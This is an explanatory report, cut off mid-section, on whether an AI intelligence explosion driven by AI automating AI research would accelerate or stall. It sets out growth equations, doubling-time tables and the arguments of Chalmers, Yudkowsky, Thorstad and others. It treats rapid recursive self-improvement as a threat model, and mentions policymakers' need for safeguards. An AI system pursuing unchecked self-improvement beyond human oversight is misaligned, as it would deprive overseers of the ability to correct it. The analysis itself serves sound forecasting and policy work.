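# Whether an intelligence explosion would continue or stall, and how to make decisions without knowing

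## What it means for an intelligence explosion to continue or stall

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and progress speeds up with each round. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

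For decades, the idea that AI systems could build better AI systems was a thought experiment. Part of it is now routine at AI companies, where AI systems write most of the code, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has settled how this process would unfold with few or no people involved.

### One round of the loop

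Suppose a research group of people, AI systems or both finds a change to the training procedure that halves the computing power (compute) needed to reach a given level of performance. The developer can now train a more capable model on the same chips. If the group instead halved the compute needed to run a finished model, the developer could run twice as many copies. Either way, the AI part of the research workforce becomes more capable or larger, and it then looks for the next improvement.

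A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this version because an improved model can be used for further research almost at once, whereas improved chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

This description doesn't guarantee acceleration. Software that gets 10% more efficient every month is improving, and the gains compound, but its growth rate is constant. Acceleration would be growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, an example from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good overlooks this difference when he writes "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine produces improvement, but whether the better machine designs its own successor faster depends on how much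 harder the next design problem is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Good's sentence for this reason, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck somewhere in the loop could prevent the explosion.

The related term "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion because it is defined in different ways. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with giving it a definite meaning: self-improvement that raises a system's capacity to improve, not only its performance on tasks. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which each system in a sequence must help produce a successor that can make further improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources. Ord's usage is broader and includes cases where humans still do nearly everything,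 and cases where the gains quickly fade. The broad usage seems better because it doesn't assume that the gains will continue. In this report, recursive self-improvement means only that AI contributes to making better AI, whether or not the gains accelerate.

### Starting, speeding up and lasting

People who argue about intelligence explosions are often answering different questions. One is whether a feedback loop starts at all, and AI has fed back into its own development for a long time. Most technologies do this to some degree, as when better computer chips run better chip-design software. AI is unusual in how much of the research work it might take over.

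Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI research being automatable and acceleration being self-sustaining. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A laboratory could meet the first condition and still make slower progress each year if every discovery made the next one sufficiently harder.

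Ideas get harder to find in most fields that economists have measured, but this alone doesn't make acceleration unlikely. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that even if each improvement takes more work than the last, the time between improvements can still shrink, provided the capacity to do the work grows faster than the work required.

A loop can accelerate today and stop accelerating later, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, suppose that running a model involves two necessary processes, each using half of the compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. However much AI improves that process, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. Computation and physics also impose limits. Chan and colleagues accept that acceleration must end somewhere, but consider it uncertain how far away that point is.

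Here, "continue" means that the growth rate of AI capability keeps rising over many rounds of improvement, though not for ever. "Stall" means that the growth rate rises at most briefly, then levels off or falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more formal definition, under which a process counts as a software intelligence explosion only if the growth rate keeps rising at a sustained proportional rate as the technology improves without limit. This definition separates lasting from temporary acceleration within a model, but no physical process could meet it, so it is less useful for describing what a government or company might experience.

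### The equation for research progress

Economists have a standard way of writing down the race between research effort and rising difficulty. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for technology in general, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that studies trends in AI, applies it to software:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \, E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

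*A* is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software, measured as how much research labour a given quantity of chips yields. The left-hand side is how fast *A* rises. *E* is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress at any given moment. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only about 1.4 times as much progress, because some of them pursue the same ideas and some of the best work can't be split up. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

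The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as the technology improves, an effect called fishing out. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* turns the left-hand side into a growth rate and leaves *A* to the power −β on the right. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology therefore halves the growth rate a fixed research staff can sustain, and if β is 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter. With any β above zero, a fixed staff produces slower and slower growth, so keeping the growth rate steady requires an ever larger research effort.

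Now let AI supply all of the effort. The amount of research labour is then the stock of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on them, so *E* = *cA*, with *c* constant as long as the chips are. Put this into the equation and the powers of *A* combine:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The outcome depends on whether λ or β is larger. Each improvement in the software raises its growth rate if λ is larger and lowers it if β is larger. If the two are equal, the software grows exponentially at a steady rate. Economists express this comparison as the ratio *r* = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. The dividing line is *r* = 1.

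More intuitively, *r* is the number of times the software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Once the software does the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the workforce. If the larger workforce produces more than one further doubling, research capacity grows faster than the problems get harder, and if it produces less than one, research capacity grows too slowly to keep up. Epoch AI calls these two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms it takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

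The derivation relies on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that research is pure thinking, with no need for compute to test ideas. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for a runaway process if experiments matter a lot and better software does little to reduce the compute they need. The second is that labour rises in proportion to *A*. This is nearly true by definition when software improves by needing less compute to run. When it improves by needing less compute to train, the result is smarter systems rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable to count smarter systems as proportionally more researchers. Ord thinks the model may instead understate the potential for an explosion, because it describes only growth in labour, and AI systems could always make themselves more intelligent as well.

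Here *r* always means λ/β, the returns to research. Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent on *A*, which is 1 + λ − β. Both conventions put the dividing line at 1, so the difference is easy to miss, but they can give different values elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, *r* is 2 here and 1.5 in Ord's notation.

### Four doublings at three values of r

Suppose AI supplies all the research effort, there is no duplication (so λ = 1 and β = 1/*r*), and the first doubling of the software takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

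| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | about 31 months |
| *r* = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| *r* = 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 180 months |

In every row the software ends up sixteen times as efficient as it began. At *r* = 2 this takes a little over two and a half years, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so the equation must fail before then. At *r* = 0.5, the bottom row, the same gain takes fifteen years. Progress there never stops, but the software gains the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking fraction of what it already has.

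Duplication changes these speeds without moving the dividing line. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, so *r* determines whether the loop accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the gap between λ and β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, *r* is still 2, but each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before instead of 71%, and four doublings take about 38 months.

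Progress can also speed up sharply at first when returns are low. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every year under human researchers, *r* is 0.5, there is again no duplication, and the handover to AI multiplies research effort tenfold overnight. The growth rate also jumps tenfold, then halves each time efficiency doubles. It returns to its old level once efficiency has risen tenfold, which takes about 16 months instead of the 40 it would have taken at the old pace. The growth rate rises only once, at the handover, and falls from then on, but anyone watching the first few months would find it hard to tell this from an explosion.

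### Three positions

On one view, the process continues because *r* is above 1 and no other bottleneck limits it, so growth in AI capability keeps speeding up through many rounds. On another, it stalls because rising difficulty or a shortage of something AI cannot supply, such as compute for experiments, cancels out the gains almost as soon as they arrive. On a third, the loop accelerates for long enough to carry AI far beyond its starting point and then runs into a limit.

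A legislator drafting rules for AI companies, or a company deciding how much of its research to hand to AI, has to act before anyone knows which view is right. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and the time available differs enormously between the rows of the table. Chan and colleagues argue that policymakers must prepare in advance because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Thirty-one months may be too short to build them from nothing, while fifteen years leaves time to watch and correct. Chan and colleagues also concede that constraints on research delay the benefits of AI, and that a government could abuse its new powers by slowing down every company except a favoured one. If the loop was going to stall anyway, society would accept these drawbacks for protection it didn't need.

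## The case that progress would keep accelerating

An intelligence explosion would continue only if AI can take over the work of making better AI, and if each improvement speeds up the search for the next one by more than rising difficulty slows it down. The second condition is harder to establish, and every version of the case depends on an assumption about it.

### Good's argument in numbered steps

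The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that a critic has to choose which premise to reject. He distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
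2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument allows for slower progress than the word "explosion" suggests. He also qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might prevent the research, or the AI systems might not want to build successors.

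He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people could in principle emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he points out that people can usually improve a program or learning algorithm soon after they get it to work.

The third premise is the one that implies an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers supports it with Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines. If every system is more intelligent than its maker by at least some fixed ratio, enough steps will lead to AI++.

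This works only if the gains don't shrink with each step. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For example, if one system is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the most promising one to attack. When he later replied to 26 commentaries on his article, he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on it.

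The thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. The argument also doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers shows that any ability will do if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with that ability, and he suggests programming as a candidate. He leaves open whether skill at science or warfare would rise along with it.

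### Better each time, or better enough each time

Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every system in this sequence is more intelligent than its maker, yet intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. If the gain stayed at 10%, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. Good's observation that a better designer can design a better designer is true in both cases.

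Chalmers argues that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design. He suggests that the gap between Alan Turing and an average person is small on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing helped give the world the computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence that each gain in intelligence would bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI, because it compares two people facing the same problem, whereas each generation of AI would face a harder problem than the last. His argument that intelligence can rise above the human level is stronger, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit.

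Even if the proportionality thesis is true, progress won't necessarily accelerate. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and takes a year to build, intelligence eventually reaches the level of AI++, but its growth rate stays constant. The growth rate rises only if the gains are more than proportionate or each generation takes less time to build than the last.

Chalmers thinks both are plausible. A 10% gain might lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%, and machines run on faster hardware than brains do. In one of his examples, a machine takes two years to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The next successor takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years if physics allowed it. Almost all of this acceleration comes from the doubling of speed. In a software intelligence explosion,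 where the chips are fixed, that speed would have to come from more efficient programs, so the acceleration would depend on how quickly AI can keep finding them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does the work itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If the two rise in direct proportion, constant recalcitrance gives steady exponential growth, and the growth rate goes up only if recalcitrance falls. Falling recalcitrance is a less demanding condition than it sounds, because recalcitrance is the effort needed for a fixed absolute gain. Even when it is constant, each doubling of intelligence takes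 twice as much effort as the one before.

### Reinvesting intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) looked for evidence about how much intelligence a system would gain from each round of using its intelligence to improve itself. He calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. Fermi's reactor reached an average of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the other neutrons alone had brought the average to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback process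 therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much growth each round produces. Yudkowsky expects the rounds to be short for AI, because a system could rewrite its own software or rent existing processors without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

He also describes the opposite possibility, in which the return is only the logarithm of the work put in, as it is for many search problems in computer science. A system that invests 1,000 units of work then gets back about 6.9 units. Adding these to the original investment raises the return by less than 0.01 units, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing, however fast the rounds are.

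People have reinvested their discoveries for centuries, and the world economy has grown steadily without an explosion. This might suggest that AI progress would neither explode nor stall, but Yudkowsky replies that people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers made people more productive but did not give them faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. AI systems could improve the equivalents of all these things, so he expects them to grow much faster than human economies.

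### What human evolution suggests about returns

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that intelligence doesn't become steeply harder to improve. Natural selection acted on our ancestors' brains in much the same way throughout, so progress should have slowed dramatically if each improvement had been far harder to find than the last. Instead, brain size, preserved tools and throat anatomy suited to speech all seem to him to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising rate. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans.

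The argument also draws on the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Despite this demand, human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains. Yudkowsky infers that better mental algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. If additional thinking were worth little, a mutation that let the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy would lead selection to favour a smaller brain that used less energy.

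One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger over time and hidden how much harder brains were becoming to improve. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably strengthened, but argues that this could have hidden only a limited increase in difficulty. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. If the benefit of each new improvement had fallen far, most improvements would have disappeared by chance and brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

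Another objection is that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees came from language, which lets knowledge accumulate across generations. A species can acquire language only once, so this advantage may be weak evidence of what further intelligence would bring. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may have barely started to benefit from shared knowledge, since they have to teach each other slowly, while AI systems could copy themselves and pass on whole skills. But he acknowledges that the first small step towards shared knowledge might have been worth more than all the remaining ones.

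His final step is to suppose that the mind improves itself. Natural selection applied roughly steady pressure from outside. If the pace instead depends on the mind's own ability, he expects the mind either to get stuck because it is too weak to make useful improvements, or to become able enough to improve itself faster and faster.

The evolutionary evidence falls just short of showing that *r* is above 1, the dividing line. If steady effort produces steady absolute gains, then β is 1 in the equation for research progress, and with no duplication of effort *r* is also 1. For *r* to be higher, the slight upward curve in the record would have to reflect rising returns, and Yudkowsky himself says that stronger selection could explain it. The result also depends on the choice of units. Chalmers notes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly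 another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Nobody knows how to convert brain volume or the quality of stone tools into ability at AI research.

The evidence does count against a severe version of diminishing returns, in which every modest gain in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the previous one. Even this conclusion applies most directly to the range between apes and humans, while an intelligence explosion would take place mostly above it. For the range above humans, Yudkowsky relies on the many ways in which human thinking is inefficient. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and people write computer programs with brains that evolved largely for dealing with other people. He argues that there is no known reason for further gains to become sharply harder just past the human level. That is a fair reason not to assume a sudden barrier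 there, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how fast the difficulty would rise.

Yudkowsky also has to show that his argument from evolution applies to engineering. He argues that engineers should find each step easier than natural selection did, because they can plan ahead and test a whole design in their imagination. But the relative difficulty of the steps could still differ. For example, engineers might take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level. He would find this astonishing, but he doesn't rule it out.

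### Removing the limit on human researchers

The modern economic version of the case replaces "intelligence" with research output, which is easier to measure. Its main source here is Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which starts from a hypothetical AI system that can do every task in AI research and development that a person could do remotely.

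It matters whether AI can do every research task or only most of them. If AI did 95% of the tasks, human researchers could concentrate on the other 5% and put 20 times as much effort into each. This would speed up research a great deal, but the number of human researchers would still limit progress on those tasks. Once AI can do the last 5% as well, that limit disappears, and the research workforce can grow as fast as the software improves.

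The initial workforce could be very large. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training can run many copies afterwards. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that these chips could already run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model, and they expected many millions within a few years. The number rises because the best way to use 100 times as much training compute is to make the model only about 10 times as large and train it on about 10 times as much data. Each copy then takes about 10 times as much compute to run, so 100 times as much compute can run about 10 times as many copies.

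These copies may not match human experts at first. Eth and Davidson allow that an AI system might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second, so 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect efficiency gains to shorten this time quickly. Their rough guess is that the larger workforce could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two.

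The single jump in research effort described so far would raise the growth rate only once. Whether the rate then keeps rising depends on *r*. The economic version assumes that *r* is above 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last. This is weaker than Chalmers's proportionality assumption in one respect, because it allows each doubling to take more work than the one before. It can also be tested. Eth and Davidson infer from past progress in software that *r* is probably above 1 today, though their range with the stock of chips held fixed includes values below 1 as well as above it.

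They accept that *r* must fall eventually, since there is a limit to how good a program a fixed set of chips can run. They think this point is far off because people learn with much less computation than AI models do. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ computations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI models of early 2025 took close to 10²⁶ to train. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore reduce the compute needed about a hundredfold, and by more for the larger models they expect by the time research is fully automated.

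A hundredfold gain is between six and seven doublings, which would be enough for a substantial acceleration. But the comparison shows only that much more efficient learning is possible, not how much research it would take to achieve it, and *r* could fall below 1 long before AI got there. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that the stock of chips is fixed when full automation arrives and that society doesn't intervene.

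### The months it takes to train a model

Even with a workforce of fast AI researchers, training time might limit the pace of progress, because developers spend months training their most powerful models and each round of improvement may require a new one. Eth and Davidson's main answer is that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for instance, they can finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model.

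Small reductions add up if they continue. Suppose the first training run after full automation takes two months:

| Length of each run compared with the last | Second run | Third run | Time for any number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 months | 2 months | no limit |
| 90% | 1.8 months | 1.6 months | 20 months |
| 75% | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 8 months |

In the second and third rows, the total time approaches a limit no matter how many runs the developer carries out. But shortening the runs uses up some of the gains in training efficiency. If the developer cuts a run to 75% of its previous length on the same chips, training must become a third more efficient just to produce a model as good as the last one, and only gains beyond that make the model better. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that progress would therefore speed up less, and that an explosion requires *r* to stay above 1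 while the runs keep getting shorter.

They also point out that not every improvement needs a long training run. Developers can give an existing model better instructions and tools, or train it briefly on a particular skill. The length of a run is also partly an economic choice. A company whose model will be out of date within weeks has a strong reason to finish sooner and accept a smaller model. Davidson used a simple simulation and related analysis to estimate that retraining would multiply the time from the first fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI by a factor of one to three.

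Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. The arithmetic supports this if *r* is well above 1. If *r* is only slightly above 1, shortening training runs could use up most of the gain that would drive the acceleration. Eth and Davidson also allow that no workaround may be enough. They treat the shortage of compute for experiments as a separate obstacle.

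### Feedback from the rest of the economy

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips, which simplifies the analysis but leaves out other ways that progress can speed up further progress. A model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) includes two of them. Advances in one field make research in other fields more productive (the technological channel), and higher output pays for more research and equipment (the economic channel). In one of their simulations, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years.

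This version depends less on the returns to software research. If *r* were slightly below 1, a software-only loop would slow down, but better chips and larger research budgets could compensate. But this version works only if these other channels are strong enough and AI can automate work outside software. Progress would also lose some of the speed that made the software-only version so alarming, because people or machines would have to build the additional chips, factories and power supplies before anyone could use them for research.

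## The case that progress would stall

Most sceptics accept that AI already helps with AI research, but they doubt that this help can keep growing faster than the research gets harder. The philosopher David Thorstad gives the fullest statement of this view in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). For the sake of argument, he accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that a long acceleration would then make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

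### How much growth the claim requires

Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, or 20 years if it doubled every two years. In Bostrom's model of an explosion, this takes just under 18 months, and intelligence becomes infinite a few days later. Few things grow like this for long, so Thorstad assigns a low initial probability to the claim that intelligence will, and asks for strong evidence before raising that probability.

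World population is an example of accelerating growth that later slowed. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the trend that reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad is right that a steep curve is poor evidence that growth will continue. But the best case for continued acceleration relies on a mechanism in which better software supplies more research labour. This produces acceleration whenever *r* is above 1, which is not an extreme assumption. Population growth slowed largely because families chose to have fewer children, a factor the population curve left out. That example is a good reason to expect surprises from outside a model, but it doesn't show how early they will come. Thorstad also sets a higher bar than "continue" as defined here, because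 he requires growth to last until machines exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice.

### The rising price of ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

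The main historical evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measure research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, which means research productivity fell eighteenfold.

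AI researchers might avoid part of this problem. Productivity falls partly because people have to learn more and more before they can contribute, and Thorstad agrees that machines are good at storing knowledge. But he argues that it falls mainly because the problems themselves get harder, and they would get harder for AIs too. Even a small rise in difficulty becomes large when it compounds over many rounds.

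The best reply is that diminishing returns determine how much research effort the next step takes, but progress can still accelerate if AI labour grows faster than the effort required. Moore's law supports this reply surprisingly well. Over the 43 years, the transistor count doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count, which corresponds to an *r* of about 5. If chips had been doing the research, and their research labour had doubled whenever the transistor count did, that labour would have grown far faster than the effort required, and the loop would have accelerated.

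This doesn't show that AI software has an *r* of 5. Doubling the transistors doesn't double research ability, and chips are an unusually favourable case. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that returns have historically diminished much less in hardware than in other sectors. It also uses Bloom and colleagues' estimates to argue that automating just 13% of tasks in every sector could be enough for explosive growth. That result includes feedback through the whole economy, so it isn't evidence that software alone could produce explosive growth.

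The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress in AI research has cost more than the last, according to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But the rising cost doesn't show whether cost or labour is growing faster.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses this comparison as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. The effects of each improvement build up from one development cycle to the next only if this number is above 1. In Burtsev's simplest model, making all research more productive speeds up progress without changing the number, so a company's research could speed up a great deal while the loop remained too weak to sustain itself.

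### Bottlenecks and physical limits

If AI can speed up only part of a process, the rest limits the total gain. Thorstad expects some part of AI development to be hard to speed up, especially where progress needs mines, factories and power supplies.

Training data is one possible current bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write its own practice problems in mathematics and programming because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Much other work has no easy way to check answers. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, so AI systems that improve themselves without outside input may run short of the variety they need.

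But a bottleneck lasts only until someone widens it or finds a way around it, and researchers would concentrate on whatever was holding them back. For the loop to stall, at least one bottleneck has to withstand this effort, and it is hard to show in advance that one will. In a 2026 note for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, two economists who worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considered bottlenecks in data, computing power and experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

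Physical limits are more certain to exist. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that densely packed circuits overheat, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. But the number of transistors on the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, or 25 doublings. A limit that takes effect after that many doublings leaves room for a great deal of acceleration first. Limits on making chips also don't directly restrict how much the software on existing chips could improve.

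### Exponential inputs, linear results

Thorstad's last argument is that performance has risen much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially. Anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to hardware has to accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years.

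This is a good argument against treating hardware growth as intelligence growth, but it depends heavily on the units chosen. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each additional 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given probability. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), objects that it greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle.

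The loop requires better models to produce more research, but it doesn't require a scale of intelligence. If every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points to a model's score, and every point multiplies research output by the same factor, then output rises exponentially as the score rises linearly. Naam's calculation, described below, depends on whether each point really does multiply output by the same factor, which is an empirical question.

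### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall.

Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of shifting from intelligence to design skill. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. If design skill is what matters, the gap between Turing and an average person may not be small, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines had any design skill. Both objections succeed against the example but leave open whether the thesis is true.

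Bostrom gives more detailed reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might stay low. For instance, the first emulation of a human brain might be easy to improve, or an AI might learn from a much larger library or run on more hardware. Thorstad finds these cases plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough to sustain an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight could produce superintelligence, or that an AI's general reasoning could become good enough to drive the AI's own improvement. Thorstad regards these two suggestions as restatements of the original hope.

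Bostrom and Thorstad disagree most sharply about Moore's law. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, falls as capacity rises. Thorstad replies that intelligence has not doubled along with hardware and that the effort rose eighteenfold.

On the transistor figures, Bostrom's model still gives an explosion even though the effort per doubling rose, because recalcitrance depends on absolute gains. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, so the effort needed per additional transistor fell more than 160,000-fold. Thorstad's reply succeeds only if intelligence rises much more slowly than the transistor count, which is plausible but brings back the problem of what units to measure intelligence in.

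### Chollet's argument from the environment

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools, writing and other people as well as a brain, and that it is always specialized for certain kinds of problem. He concluded that a much better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them. Chollet added that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet he saw roughly steady scientific progress even though resources were growing exponentially. He attributed this to friction, such as problems getting harder and coordination taking more effort.

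Others have made similar arguments since. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of smartphones, whose sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 until the market saturated around 2015. In his 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert predicts that adding more agents and computing power will produce more and more loss and repetition.

Later progress counts against Chollet's suggestion that an environment built by and for people would keep AI near human level. In 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The way AI acquired such abilities still partly supports him, because models learned from an enormous amount of human writing and then practised on tasks that a program could grade. The environment matters, but developers can build new ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel,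 whom Smith quotes, expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist now. These would help least with work that no program can grade.

Chollet's point about friction has held up better. AI progress has depended on rapidly growing spending, and *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) mentions sceptics who observe that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing faster than its models' capabilities. But science has relied on a human workforce that grows by a few per cent a year. Friction strong enough to cancel that growth might not cancel that of an AI workforce that doubles every few months.

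### Naam's estimate of the loop's strength

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of other technologies, and he says he could be wrong.

His estimate uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies three numbers:

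$$\text{loop strength} = \text{return to research} \times \text{effort gained from capability} \times \text{capability gained from algorithms}$$

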